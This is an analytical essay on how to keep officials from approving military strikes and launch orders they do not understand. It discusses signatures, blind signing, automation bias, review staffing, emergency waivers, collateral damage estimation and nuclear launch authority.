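# Delays, adversarial briefings, effects statements and dissent channels as remedies for uninformed approval of military orders

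## Why a valid approval may not be an informed one

Many military orders, such as those to bomb a building, attack a list of targets, or let a weapon system fire without further approval, require an official's approval before anyone carries them out. The requirement exists so that someone with authority weighs the order first. But an official can validly approve an order without understanding what it will do.

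Four procedures aim to prevent uninformed approval. An *effects statement* is a required written account of what the order will probably do, including the harm, the uncertainty and the age of the evidence. In an *adversarial briefing*, someone presents the official with the best case against the order before the decision. An *enforced delay* is a minimum time between when an order is presented and when it takes effect, which the official cannot shorten alone. A *dissent channel* is a formal way to object, with protection against punishment. These procedures address different failures, so which one would help depends on why the official did not understand the order.

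### What a signature proves

Electronic approval can take the form of a digital signature. The signatory holds a private key, a secret number that no one else should have. Under the *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for unclassified federal systems, a computer condenses the message into a short digest, then combines the digest with the private key to produce the signature, a string of bits. Anyone with the matching public key, which need not be secret, can check the signature against the message. The check fails if someone has changed even one digit of the coordinates in a strike order after it was signed.

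A successful signature check shows that a holder of the private key signed the order and that the order has not changed since. It also gives third parties evidence that the signatory cannot easily disown later, a property called non-repudiation. The result is the same whether the official studied the order for a day, approved it in the middle of a phone call, or had no part in it because a thief signed with a stolen key. A *valid signature* therefore proves that an authorized person or key approved a given order, but proves nothing about what that person understood. Non-repudiation makes this problem worse because it ties officials firmly to orders they may never have understood.

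A single official can lose or abuse a key, so organizations often require several officials to approve an order. Under *threshold authorization*, an order takes effect once a set number of signers approve it. A *signer* is an official whose approval the order needs. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to build such a rule into the key itself. If the rule requires three of five signers, the key is a number D hidden in a curve, q(x) = D + ax + bx², with a and b picked at random. Each of the five officials receives one point on the curve, from q(1) to q(5). Any three points determine the curve and so reveal D, which is q(0). Two points leave every possible D equally likely, provided that the arithmetic is done modulo a prime number. The organization can therefore still sign after losing two of the five points, while a spy who steals only two cannot.

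Shamir's device briefly reassembles the key each time it signs. In newer schemes, as NIST's *Multi-Party Threshold Cryptography* explains, the officials' machines compute the signature jointly without reassembling the key. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invites designs whose output can be used in place of the output from the ordinary single-key version. A simpler design, common in cryptocurrency, gives each signer a separate key and has software count the signatures.

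Shamir gives the example of a company whose cheques need approval from any three executives, so a dishonest executive would need two accomplices to forge one. The threshold guards against loss, theft and treachery, but three honest executives can meet it without reading the cheque.

Something close to that happened at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit on 21 February 2025. According to Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), attackers had tampered with the web interface through which the exchange's signers approved transfers. The signers thought they were authorizing routine transactions, but the data they signed replaced the program that ran their wallet with one the attackers controlled, and the attackers took about $1.5 billion. NCC Group's *In depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack* reports that the wallet required at least three signers.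 Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe’s transaction security* quotes Bybit's chief executive as saying that all of them saw a display with the correct address. The signatures were genuine, but the extra signers added little protection because they all saw the same false information.

Security engineers call this *blind signing*: approving a message whose real content or effect the signer cannot see or read. (A blind *signature* is something else, a privacy technique that hides the message from the signer on purpose, as *Blockchain Signatures to Ensure Information Integrity and Non-Repudiation in the Digital Era* (2025) describes.)

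### What informed approval requires

Medicine has dealt with the gap between valid and informed approval for longer. In *Informed Consent*, Beauchamp and Faden (1995) distinguish two meanings of the term. In hospitals and regulations, it often means any approval that satisfies the institution's rules, such as a signed form. In the stricter sense, patients give informed consent only if they intentionally authorize the treatment, with substantial understanding and substantial freedom from control by others. Either can occur without the other. For example, a thoughtful minor may understand and agree but have no legal power to consent. In a 1982 survey they cite, only 26 percent of US physicians connected informed consent with the patient's giving permission or agreeing to treatment. Most seemed to think it meant explaining things to the patient.

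*Informed approval* applies the stricter meaning to orders. The signer knows what the order does, its foreseeable effects, the main doubts about it and the alternatives, and can refuse. For patients, Beauchamp and Faden limit the requirement to material risks, the ones a reasonable person needs to understand to choose among the alternatives. By the same test, a signer needs only the facts that could change the decision.

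Approving a military order requires a stricter standard than medical consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* reviews arguments by some philosophers that a patient's consent is valid if the patient had a fair opportunity to understand, even if the patient did not take it. That is defensible when the patient bears the consequences. But when someone signs an order without reading the file carefully, the consequences fall on other people who never agreed to it, so a fair opportunity to read the file is not enough.

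A signer can validly approve an order while understanding little about it. In a hypothetical case, Order 114 calls for an air strike at 02:00 on a warehouse that an intelligence unit says holds drone parts. The order needs signatures from three of five signers, and two have signed when it reaches a colonel at 01:40.

A colonel's screen shows a reference number and the words "renewal, northern package", which the colonel takes to mean an extension of last week's surveillance flights. The data the colonel signs include coordinates and a weapon type, but in a code that the screen does not translate, so the colonel does not know what action the signature approves.

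The colonel also does not know the effects. The warehouse shares a wall with a pumping station that supplies a hospital. An engineer on the planning staff expects the blast to cut off the hospital's water, but the file does not mention this.

The newest image of the site is eleven weeks old, and one analyst believes the drone workshop has moved out, but the analyst's note never left the intelligence unit. The colonel did receive the targeting software's score of 94 percent, and in the colonel's experience the software is usually right.

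The colonel does not hear that a reconnaissance flight could settle the question in two days, or that planners had considered hitting the delivery trucks on an empty road instead.

Finally, the order already has two signatures, one of them the commanding general's, and the last officer to delay one of the general's orders lost a posting over it. The colonel would not feel free to refuse even if fully informed.

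The colonel signs. The signature passes its check, the software counts three of five, and the aircraft takes off.

### Why officials approve what they do not understand

No single procedure would have put Order 114 right. Its failures had six causes, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Cause | In Order 114 | Remedy aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The file omits the pumping station | Effects statement; for doubts that the planners leave out, an adversarial briefing |
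| Unreadable information | The screen does not translate the coordinates and weapon type | Effects statement in plain language, tied to the data that the signer signs |
| No time | The order arrives 20 minutes before the strike | Enforced delay |
| Automation bias | The colonel trusts the 94 percent score | Adversarial briefing that attacks the machine's output |
| Deference to superiors or fellow signers | The colonel assumes that the first two signers checked | Adversarial briefing, before the signer learns how others decided |
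| Fear of refusing | An earlier objector lost a posting | Dissent channel |

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) names training, information, time and procedures as what a decision-maker needs to exercise judgment over an attack. None of the four remedies supplies training, so a signer who does not know what a given weapon does to a shared wall may read an accurate effects statement and still not understand what it implies.

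An approver may be uninformed because information was missing or because it was unreadable. The two problems look the same from outside, but adding documents fixes only the first. The best evidence on unreadable information comes from cryptocurrency wallets, whose users often have to approve raw code. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (Qin and Duan, 2026) tested 128 experienced wallet users on simulated requests, shown either in the usual format or with a plain-language summary and a colored risk label. The summary and label cut approvals of a request for unlimited access to the user's funds from 36.5 to 9.8 percent, and approvals of a phishing request from 32.7 to 17.7 percent. They also raised approvals of a harmless login from 61.5 to 86.3 percent, so participants did not simply become more cautious. People shown the usual format rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 on the two dangerous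 requests, which suggests that a signer's feeling of having understood a request is poor evidence of actual understanding.

Qin and Duan report 64 people in each group, but the percentages fit groups of 52 and 51, and nobody had real money at stake. A more important limitation is that the label told people which requests were dangerous, and participants mentioned the labels more than anything else. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from people obeying a machine that happened to be right. One participant recognized this problem: "If it ever got something wrong, that would be worse than no explanation".

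That participant was worried about *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which is easy to confuse with lack of time. Human Rights Watch relays reporting by *+972 Magazine* on Lavender, a system that generated tens of thousands of nominations of suspected members of armed groups in Gaza. Israeli intelligence officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each, in many cases confirming only that the target was male, although they knew that the system made errors. They may have had too many nominations to spend longer on each, or they may have trusted the system and seen no need to. A longer minimum review time would help with the first problem, but officers who trusted the system would wait out the extra minutes and approve the same names.

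The two causes also reinforce each other. In a 2026 paper asking Congress to require human involvement in lethal engagements, the US advocacy group ARI cites research showing that automation bias grows as the time to decide shrinks. A delay may therefore weaken the bias somewhat, but unlike an argument against a particular output, it gives the signer no reason to doubt that output.

Deference and fear both end in silent agreement. A deferential signer raises no objection because they assume that the general knows more or that the other signers looked. With five signers, each can assume this of the other four. Hearing a specific objection, such as the age of the image, makes that assumption harder to maintain. A frightened signer may already have the objection, and a briefing only gives them more to keep quiet about. This fear can exist even if nobody has made a threat. The Stanford Encyclopedia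 of Philosophy notes that the norm in medicine is to treat consent as invalid when a patient has good reason to fear worse care after saying no, even if the doctor never hinted at it. An officer who has watched a colleague lose a posting is in much the same position. Protecting signers who refuse addresses that fear, though under a three-of-five rule one protected refusal does not by itself stop an order.

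### A strike, a batch or a standing permission

What counts as understanding also depends on what the official is approving. The conditions apply unchanged to a single strike, like Order 114, because it involves one place, one set of likely effects and one body of evidence, and a signer with enough time can go through all of it.

Suppose a signer is asked to approve a list of 40 targets, each with a 95 percent chance of being correct, independently of the rest. The signer should expect two mistakes, and the chance that the whole list is correct is about 13 percent. Nobody can say which targets are wrong, so approving the list means accepting those mistakes. To be informed, the signer would have to know the error rate, how it was measured, and which targets rest on the weakest evidence. The signer must also be able to reject single targets, because a doubt about one target will rarely stop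 the approval if the only alternative is to reject all 40.

With a *standing authorization*, the official approves a class of actions in advance, within stated limits, and nobody approves each action. ARI reports that US policy counts a weapon system as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after activation. Switching on such a system is a standing authorization. The official can know the limits of place, time and target type, how the system behaves near those limits, and who can switch it off, but cannot know the targets, because the system has not chosen them yet. For a standing authorization, the power to refuse has to include the power to withdraw permission later.

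Officials can also grant a standing authorization without realizing it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, after a US Patriot air-defense battery shot down an allied Tornado jet, the Army began keeping launchers on standby so that a person would have to take a deliberate step before any launch. According to ARI, a tactical director then ordered launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare. The system engaged automatically, and the Patriots hit a second friendly aircraft. The order was genuine and came from the right person, but the director either had not known that readying the launchers would let the system fire automatically or had forgotten it under pressure.

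An approval can also stop being informed after it is given. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) cites Project Maven, a US military system that began as a tool for analyzing video and that operators later used for targeting. The paper calls this "intention creep" and argues that such a change should prompt a new legal review. A standing authorization can be extended to new uses in the same way, so a signer who understood it fully on the first day may, months later, be answerable for uses that nobody described at the time.

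## Choosing which orders can wait, and counting the reviewers they need

All four remedies take time or staff, so whoever designs an approval process has to decide which orders get them. Order 114, the strike on the warehouse, could have waited for days, but an order to shoot down a missile 40 seconds from hitting a ship cannot wait. If nobody has sorted orders beforehand, the signer has to do it at the moment of approval, often while a superior waits on the line for an answer.

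Whether an order can wait, and how many reviewers it needs, depends mostly on four properties. The first is whether its effects can be reversed. Officers who jam a radio relay can switch the jammer off and check their reasoning afterwards, but they can't undo a bombing, so the review has to come first. The scale of the possible harm determines how many people should review the order. Novelty limits how far earlier decisions can replace a new one, since a standing authorization makes sense only for actions whose results people already know. Finally, the harm that waiting would cause limits how long the order can be delayed.

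| Order | Can anyone undo it? | Harm if it is a mistake | Is it familiar? | Cost of waiting | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jam a radio relay for ten minutes | Yes | Small, unless ambulances use the frequency | Yes | Small | One signer, with a check afterwards |
| Shoot down a missile about to hit a ship | No | Hundreds of deaths if the "missile" is an airliner | Crews drill for it | The ship, within seconds | Standing authorization with strict limits |
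| Order 114 | No | Deaths at the site and a hospital without water | Only in part, because of the pumping station next door | Probably small | Full delay and full review |
| Strike a missile launcher that is about to drive away | No | Depends on who is nearby | Yes | The target escapes | Shortened review under an emergency waiver |

The harm from waiting is the easiest of these to exaggerate, because the planners who estimate it usually want the strike. Order 114 had a deadline of 02:00, but only the plan set that time, and the warehouse would still have been there the next night. A useful rule is to make planners write down what the force would lose by waiting an hour, six hours or a day, and how they know.

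### The quick test

Naval officers face the same problem with less time. In 1987 the frigate USS *Stark* held its fire as an Iraqi jet approached, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. A year later the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making* (Cohen, Freeman and Thompson, 1998) treats the two incidents as opposite errors and offers officers a "quick test" for when to stop and think. Under the test, an officer should keep thinking if the risk of delay is acceptable, a mistake would have serious consequences, and the situation is unfamiliar or puzzling. Otherwise the officer should probably act at once on the best current judgment.

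The test came from interviews with active-duty officers, including accounts of nine incidents in which they had to decide whether to fire on an unidentified aircraft or vessel. Less experienced officers tended to take the enemy weapon's range from the manual and stop thinking once their ship was inside it. More experienced officers asked from what distance this enemy had fired in the past, whether there was enough moonlight, and what the pilot would have to do before launching. They often found that they had more time than the manual's range would have led them to expect, and they used some of it to prepare a fast response in case they were wrong.

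In one incident, a low-flying aircraft approached a US cruiser from the direction of Iran and did not answer identification signals. Its slow speed was the only sign that it was not attacking. The officer responsible for air defense considered four explanations of why a hostile aircraft might fly so slowly, found none of them convincing, and held fire. As a precaution, the officer pointed the ship's fire-control radar at the aircraft, which promptly switched on its transponder and identified itself as friendly.

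Cohen and colleagues built a training course around these habits and tested it twice on a simulated warship display. At the Surface Warfare Officers School in Newport, 40 officers took a 90-minute version while 20 others heard a lecture on problem solving and discussed their jobs. At the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, 35 officers took a four-hour version, with no control group. The experimenters paused each scenario three times and asked the officers what an approaching aircraft or vessel intended, what evidence conflicted with that assessment, and what they would do.

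The trained officers in Newport listed 1.4 pieces of conflicting evidence per pause, compared with 0.9 in the control group. They were also about twice as likely to have a contingency plan for opening fire, though only 13 percent did. The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the retired officer who had designed the scenarios. In one of the two Newport scenarios, 77 percent of trained officers agreed with the designer, compared with 43 percent of the control group. In one of the two Monterey scenarios, agreement rose from 60 to 81 percent, although the gain was statistically significant at only one of the three pauses. Accuracy did not change in the other scenario at either school. The officers' confidence did not fall. *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, by Cohen, Freeman and colleagues, reports a related Army experiment that also found no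 loss of confidence.

This is fairly good evidence that a few hours of training help officers find weaknesses in their own judgments. It is little evidence for the quick test, which was only one of four parts of the course. The pauses gave everyone time to think, so the experiments didn't measure whether officers chose the right moments to stop thinking and act. The reasons to use the quick test are that the interviews support it and that it is sensible.

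The people who design an approval process can ask the same questions about whole classes of orders in advance, when nobody is in a hurry. The question about familiarity needs care, though, because orders can look more familiar than they are. The colonel's screen described Order 114 as a "renewal", and a list of software-generated targets can make a thousand different places look alike. If an order could kill many people by mistake, a familiar appearance is a reason to shorten the review but not to skip it.

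### Nuclear launch, with and without a clock

Nuclear launch shows most clearly how the harm from waiting affects whether an order can be delayed, because the other three properties hardly vary. Any nuclear strike is irreversible, vastly destructive and close to unprecedented. In the United States only the president can order one. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, reports expert estimates that a president who learned of incoming missiles would have less than ten minutes to decide before the ability to respond was at risk. Land-based missiles could leave their silos two minutes after the order, and no one could recall them.

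No such deadline applies if a president proposes to use nuclear weapons when no attack is under way. The officers who receive the order can ask questions and bring in advisers. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that he would first have called his own operations center to ask why the president was raising the subject. But Jonas and McWhorter (2023) note in *Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that a crisis may call for speed even when no nuclear attack threatens the country.

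The ten minutes also depend partly on earlier choices. Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* compares a president under apparent attack to a conductor on a runaway train, and says the president may be pushed into "retaliating" against a false alarm. Former defense secretary William Perry and the policy analyst Tom Collina would take land-based missiles off alert and give up the option of launching them on warning, because they think deterrence does not require an immediate response. Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official whom Knight-Boyle interviewed, objects that the missiles' guidance systems often fail to restart after a shutdown, and that two countries with missiles off alert would race to ready them in a crisis. But Weaver also says a president has less need to launch on warning when bombers are on alert and more submarines are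 at sea, because more weapons would survive an attack. Knight-Boyle worries that an adversary could take these preparations as a step toward war.

Conventional forces can also gain time, usually at lower cost. If a strike is urgent because the target may disappear, a second surveillance drone to track it may be more useful than faster approval.

Betts and Waxman (2017), in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, propose different rules for first use and retaliation. A first strike would need two certifications besides the president's order. The secretary of defense, or a designee, would certify that the order came from the president, and the attorney general, or a designee, would certify that it was legal. Neither requirement would apply "under conditions of enemy attack". They wrote the proposal in the week of a Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2017) hearing on launch authority, the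 first by either chamber's foreign relations committee since 1976.

Betts and Waxman want to keep presidents from starting a nuclear war without enough thought and officers from disobeying a president on their own initiative. Currently, an officer who receives an apparently irrational order must comply or risk a charge of insubordination. With certification, the officer could legally refuse an uncertified order. Requiring two more officials to certify an order would also make it harder for a hacker or a rogue aide to inject a false one.

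*The Danger of Tampering with America's Nuclear Command and Control System (2017)*, a direct reply, defends the existing arrangements as having helped deter nuclear use for more than seventy years. That record is weak evidence about this reform because no president ordered a first strike during those years, so it cannot show how the system would respond to such an order.

The boundary between first use and retaliation is a more serious problem. Knight-Boyle asks who would decide that "conditions of enemy attack" exist, and warns that a dispute over this could slow a launch or confuse the chain of command. Definitions vary. Jonas and McWhorter would let the president act alone after a nuclear attack on an ally, or after a conventional attack that threatened the country's survival. Such a wide exemption avoids paralysis, but gives a president more ways to describe a first strike as a response.

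The scheme also faces a constitutional objection, which Betts and Waxman expected, because it gives unelected officials something close to a veto over the commander in chief. They answer that certification helps ensure the military carries out the president's real orders. Jonas and McWhorter accept the need for more approvers but would choose different ones. They argue that the attorney general has little to do with daily military affairs, while the vice president, who is first in line to inherit the decision, has no role in Betts and Waxman's plan. They would require the vice president and the secretary of defense to agree to first use, and leave the size and type of strike to the president. They think consultation alone would not be enough because a president can ignore advice.

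All of this assumes that the extra officials would be willing to say no, but cabinet members owe their jobs to the president. *Trump, Iran, Nuclear Weapons* (2026) notes that executive-branch lawyers accepted the White House's account of the facts when they approved strikes on boats that it linked to drug cartels, and predicts that they would do the same if the president wanted to use nuclear weapons. Slovic and McDermott (2026), in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, still look to senior officials, along with Congress, to stop such an order. If the more pessimistic view is right, certification would add little independent judgment.

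Even willing certifiers would not make the president's approval informed. The two certificates cover only the identity of the person giving the order and the order's legality. The attorney general could hardly judge legality without an estimate of civilian deaths, but the proposal does not require anyone to show the president that estimate. First use mainly offers time, and the proposal would be stronger if it said how the president and the certifiers must use that time.

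### A thousand orders a day

For conventional strikes, the harder constraint is often the number of orders. The US military reportedly selected roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of its 2026 campaign against Iran, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). A single signer who had to approve 1,000 targets in 24 hours, working without a break, would have 86.4 seconds for each.

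Holding every order for 30 minutes delays each strike by half an hour, but the force can still strike almost as many targets in a day and needs no more staff, because after the first half hour orders leave the queue as fast as they enter it. By Little's law, the average number of orders waiting equals the arrival rate multiplied by the time each one waits. At 1,000 orders a day, about 41.7 arrive each hour, so about 21 are pending at any moment.

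The signer still has 86.4 seconds for each order. The hold leaves time to cancel an order if new information turns up, but it does not add anyone to look for that information.

Actually reviewing each order for thirty minutes takes 500 person-hours a day, or 1,500 if three signers must each review every order. If each reviewer can read carefully for eight hours a day, which is optimistic, the force needs 63 reviewers in the first case and 188 in the second. About 21 orders are still in the system at any moment, as with the hold, but each now has one or three reviewers working on it. The hold adds only latency, meaning the time an order takes to get through the process, but review also requires staff.

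Averages also understate the staff required, because orders do not arrive evenly. With 21 reviewers on duty around the clock, one per order, the staff could only just keep up, and any burst of orders would create a backlog that took hours to clear. If arrivals are random and review times vary widely around 30 minutes, standard queueing formulas give a long-run average wait of nearly three hours before a review begins. With 25 reviewers, the average wait falls to about two minutes. A process with no spare capacity will therefore put its signers under pressure to hurry, even if it has enough staff for the average load.

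Sorting the orders greatly reduces the review time needed. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 orders resemble Order 114 and get three half-hour reviews each, which takes 75 person-hours. Another 250 get one ten-minute review (about 42 person-hours), and the remaining 700 get a two-minute check (about 23). The total is 140 person-hours, or 18 people working eight hours each. But the 700 orders in the last group get barely more attention than the lone signer could have given them, so safety depends on sorting them correctly. If someone files Order 114 under "familiar", it will probably be approved. One safeguard is to pull 20 orders at random from that group each day and give them the full review before approval, which takes another 30 person-hours.

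The calculation can also start from the number of reviewers. Twenty reviewers working eight hours each have 160 person-hours, enough to give about 106 orders three half-hour reviews. A commander with that staff who wants 1,000 strikes a day has to find more reviewers, accept less review of each order or order fewer strikes. Most of the US Senate bills that Just Security compares require some form of human control over military AI but don't specify how much time and information the humans need. A legal minimum for review time would in effect be a staffing requirement, which may be one reason legislators have not set one.

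### Emergency waivers

Some orders that deserve a full review cannot wait for one. If the review rules allowed no exceptions, officers would be tempted to ignore them in an emergency, so the process needs a waiver, which is a recorded decision to shorten or skip a step for a particular order.

The person who grants it should be someone with no stake in the strike, such as a duty officer from outside the unit, and not the planner who wants the strike or the signer whose delay it would shorten. That officer must also be reachable. Knight-Boyle objects to requiring a second official's consent for a nuclear launch partly because an attack might kill that official or cut off communications. Betts and Waxman allow for designees, and a conventional command can keep a roster of several duty officers, any one of whom may decide.

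Suppose at 14:10 a drone crew sees a missile launcher preparing to leave and expects it to move within 15 minutes. The normal rule is a 30-minute hold and three reviews. The duty officer grants a waiver that cuts the hold to five minutes and the reviews to one, a check of the live video for people and buildings nearby. The signer still gets a short account of the likely harm and can refuse. The waiver applies only to this launcher at this location and expires at 14:30. If the launcher drives into a town at 14:20, the planner has to request a new one, because the original covered a strike on an isolated road.

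Waivers become routine partly because asking for one takes two minutes, while the full process takes half an hour and three people. An officer who refuses a waiver may also get the blame if the target escapes, whereas the harm from a bad strike may not come to light for months, if ever. Each waiver without a visible disaster makes the next one look safer than it is. Planners can also manufacture an emergency by sending the file late, as happened with Order 114. The planning staff's own lateness should never justify a waiver, but the launcher's departure does, because the planners did not cause it.

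Understaffing has the same effect on a larger scale. If 1,000 orders arrive each day and the reviewers can handle 700, the backlog grows by 300 a day and reaches 2,100 after a week. Commanders will then waive the review to clear the queue, even if the rules allow waivers only in emergencies. A waiver rate that stays near 30 percent is a sign that the force has too few reviewers or too many orders.

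Expiry, a second person and later review each limit a different abuse. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 combines expiry with later review. As Jonas and McWhorter summarize it, a president who sends troops into new hostilities must notify Congress within 48 hours and end the engagement within 60 days unless Congress authorizes it. That arrangement suits a deployment, which can be stopped, but a strike is over in seconds. For strikes, the permission itself has to expire so that one emergency doesn't cover the next day's targets. Of these limits, only the second person can stop a bad strike before it happens, and only if that person hears the reason for the hurry and can reject it.

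A review after the strike can show whether the claimed urgency was real. Within a few days, someone from another command should check whether the launcher was about to move and what the skipped reviews would have found. If most of the targets described as fleeing stayed where they were, the duty officers are accepting weak excuses. The command should also count waivers by unit and by the officer who granted them, and set a ceiling, such as 5 percent of orders in a week. Above that ceiling, it must add reviewers or slow the pace of strikes. Officers should still be able to get a waiver in a real emergency after the ceiling is reached, since otherwise they would have a reason to stop recording waivers.

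## Requiring a written statement of foreseeable effects

When an order can wait for a full review, the first thing the signer should receive is an effects statement.

### What goes into it

The statement first describes the act in one plain sentence, giving the weapon, place and time. It then lists the results the planners expect and gives two estimates of harm to civilians, the expected harm and the worst plausible harm. A single average would hide the difference between a strike that will almost certainly kill three people and one that has a 1 percent chance of killing 300. The statement then covers how the enemy might retaliate, how confident the analysts are, and the date of each key fact. The last two entries, which planners are most likely to leave out, are what would make the order wrong and what else the force could do, including taking no action.

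For Order 114, the warehouse strike that the colonel took for a renewal of surveillance flights, the statement might have looked like this:

| Entry | Order 114 |
|---|---|
| Act | Drop two 500-pound bombs on a warehouse in the northern district at 02:00 tonight. |
| Expected result | Destroys drone parts, if they are still there. The enemy could probably resume work elsewhere within a month. |
| Expected civilian harm | Up to three deaths at the site. The blast breaks the pumping station next door, and a hospital loses its water supply. Its tank lasts about a day. |
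| Worst plausible harm | Stored explosives go off and kill 10 to 20 people in nearby houses. The station stays shut for two weeks and patients die. |
| Escalation | The enemy may attack our side's waterworks, as it did after a similar strike in spring. |
| Confidence | High that the warehouse held drone parts, but only moderate that it still does. The software's 94 percent score rests on the old image. |
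| Dates | Newest image: 11 weeks old. Last report from a person at the site: 9 weeks. Engineer's advice on the water supply: yesterday. |
| What would make this wrong | The workshop has moved out, as one analyst believes. |
| Alternatives | Wait two days for a reconnaissance flight, hit the delivery trucks on an empty road, or do nothing. |

The colonel could read the statement in about two minutes. The engineer, the analyst and the planners already knew its most important parts, but nobody had to put them on one page.

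The statement must also describe the order the colonel actually signs. Software can compute one digest from the order and the statement, so that the signature covers both. Someone still has to check that the coordinates match the place described, preferably on a separate device, because the Bybit signers all relied on the same false display.

### The duty of precaution

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, already obliges attackers to find out much of what an effects statement would cover. They must take constant care to spare civilians. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. They must not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and they must cancel or suspend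 an attack if it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive or that the target is not military. They must also warn civilians where circumstances permit and, when several targets have similar military value, choose the one that endangers civilians least.

The United States has not joined the protocol, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes these precautions as binding customary law. What is feasible depends on the time and resources available. According to the analysis, the duty requires at least reasonably current data when the target is fixed and the attacker can easily observe it. US forces lacked such data when they struck a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026.

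Article 57's duty to verify is a reason to record dates and confidence levels, and its duty to choose among methods is a reason to list alternatives. The duty to cancel is a good reason to write down what would make the order wrong, so that the aircrew knows what to look for. But the article does not require a written record, so a commander can weigh all this mentally, or fail to, and nobody can tell afterwards which happened. It also concerns harm to civilians from the attack, so it does not oblige anyone to estimate the risk of a wider war.

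### Collateral damage estimation

US forces carry out part of the duty by calculation, using the method in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). A newer edition dates from July 2024, and the Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) still has the same five levels. Analysts qualify by taking a course of about 40 hours and scoring at least 80 percent on both parts of an exam.

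The method starts with five questions. Has someone positively identified the target? Are there civilians or protected objects within the weapon's range? Would another weapon or method of attack spare them? If not, how many civilian casualties should the force expect? Would that be excessive, and does a more senior commander have to decide?

To answer them, an analyst draws a hazard area around the target. Its radius comes from tables that combine the weapon's effects with errors in aiming and in locating the target. If the area contains no civilian objects, the estimate is "low" and the analysis can usually stop. Otherwise the analyst moves to the next level, where tighter restrictions on the weapon usually shrink the area.

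Level 1 uses one large radius for almost every conventional weapon. Level 2 assumes a guided weapon, and level 3 assumes a particular warhead and fuze. At level 4, the analyst considers how well nearby buildings would withstand the blast, and bombs must normally explode underground or inside the target. Level 5 is a casualty estimate, which analysts must also make for any target with both military and civilian uses.

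People can still get hurt when the estimate is low. For the first three levels, the threshold is a chance of less than 10 percent that an unprotected person standing in the open will be seriously wounded.

At level 5, analysts multiply the affected floor area by the usual number of people per 1,000 square feet for that kind of building and time of day, then by a casualty factor. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2009 edition, the factor was either 1.0 or 0.25. Suppose the hazard area covers 8,000 square feet of an apartment building with two people per 1,000 square feet at night, or 16 people in total. The estimate is four casualties if the building lies entirely in the outer half of the hazard radius, but 16 if one corner reaches into the inner half. Moving the aim point by a meter could therefore quadruple the estimate while barely changing the danger.

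The larger problems are in what the method leaves out. It excludes secondary explosions from stored fuel or ammunition, as well as passing cars and pedestrians whose presence analysts can't predict. It also assumes that weapons work as designed and that the target has been correctly identified, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff note that most collateral damage incidents come from misidentification.

Several of these gaps mattered in Mosul in March 2017, when a US bomb aimed at two snipers set off explosives that ISIS had planted in the same building, and more than 100 civilians died. The trade publication Defense Daily reports that the officer who approved the strike did not know civilians were inside. The investigating general concluded that the officer would have refused if aware of them. Planners had skipped even an informal estimate because the snipers threatened Iraqi troops within 65 meters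 and earlier surveillance suggested that few civilians were likely there. Bad weather had blocked video of the building for two days. An estimate might have prompted someone to look harder for civilians, but the method would not have accounted for the explosives.

Order 114 would have exposed two other weaknesses. An analyst would probably have noticed the pumping station, but the casualty formula counts people in and around buildings near the explosion, not patients across town who need the water. The 77-day-old image would also have passed, because the 2015 edition requires analysts to warn the commander only if they have no imagery less than 90 days old. A signer who sees that the image met the standard, but not its date, has no reason to ask whether the workshop might have moved since it was taken.

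### Presidential findings for covert action

US law requires the president to sign a document called a finding for any covert action, meaning a secret operation abroad in which the government intends to hide its role. The current rules date mainly from 1991. The president must determine that the operation supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The finding must name the agencies involved and disclose whether outsiders will take part. In an emergency the president may decide first, but staff must record the decision at once and produce the written finding within 48 hours. A finding cannot approve an operation retroactively. The president must report the finding to the congressional intelligence committees, or in extraordinary circumstances to a smaller group of leaders.

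The ban on retroactive approval followed the Iran-Contra affair. In December 1985 President Reagan signed a finding to cover an arms shipment to Iran that had already happened, and national security adviser John Poindexter later destroyed the document. Reagan signed another finding on 17 January 1986. Its text was almost identical to that of a finding from eleven days earlier, but the cover memorandum proposed a major change: the United States would supply the weapons more directly instead of leaving the sales to Israel. Reagan told the Tower Commission, which investigated the affair, that he had been briefed on the memorandum but had not read it.

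A finding makes it hard for a president to deny responsibility, but it does little to ensure that the president understands what he or she is approving. The law does not require it to estimate deaths, give the age of the intelligence or list the alternatives. The 1986 case also shows the danger of putting the important change in an attachment. A signer who recognizes the main document may assume that nothing has changed, as the colonel did when he saw the word "renewal".

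### Environmental impact statements

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, comes closer to an effects statement. Before taking a major action that would significantly affect the environment, a federal agency must describe the reasonably foreseeable effects, the harm it cannot avoid, and a reasonable range of alternatives, including no action. The agency may still choose a harmful project. The Supreme Court wrote in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) that the act prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action".

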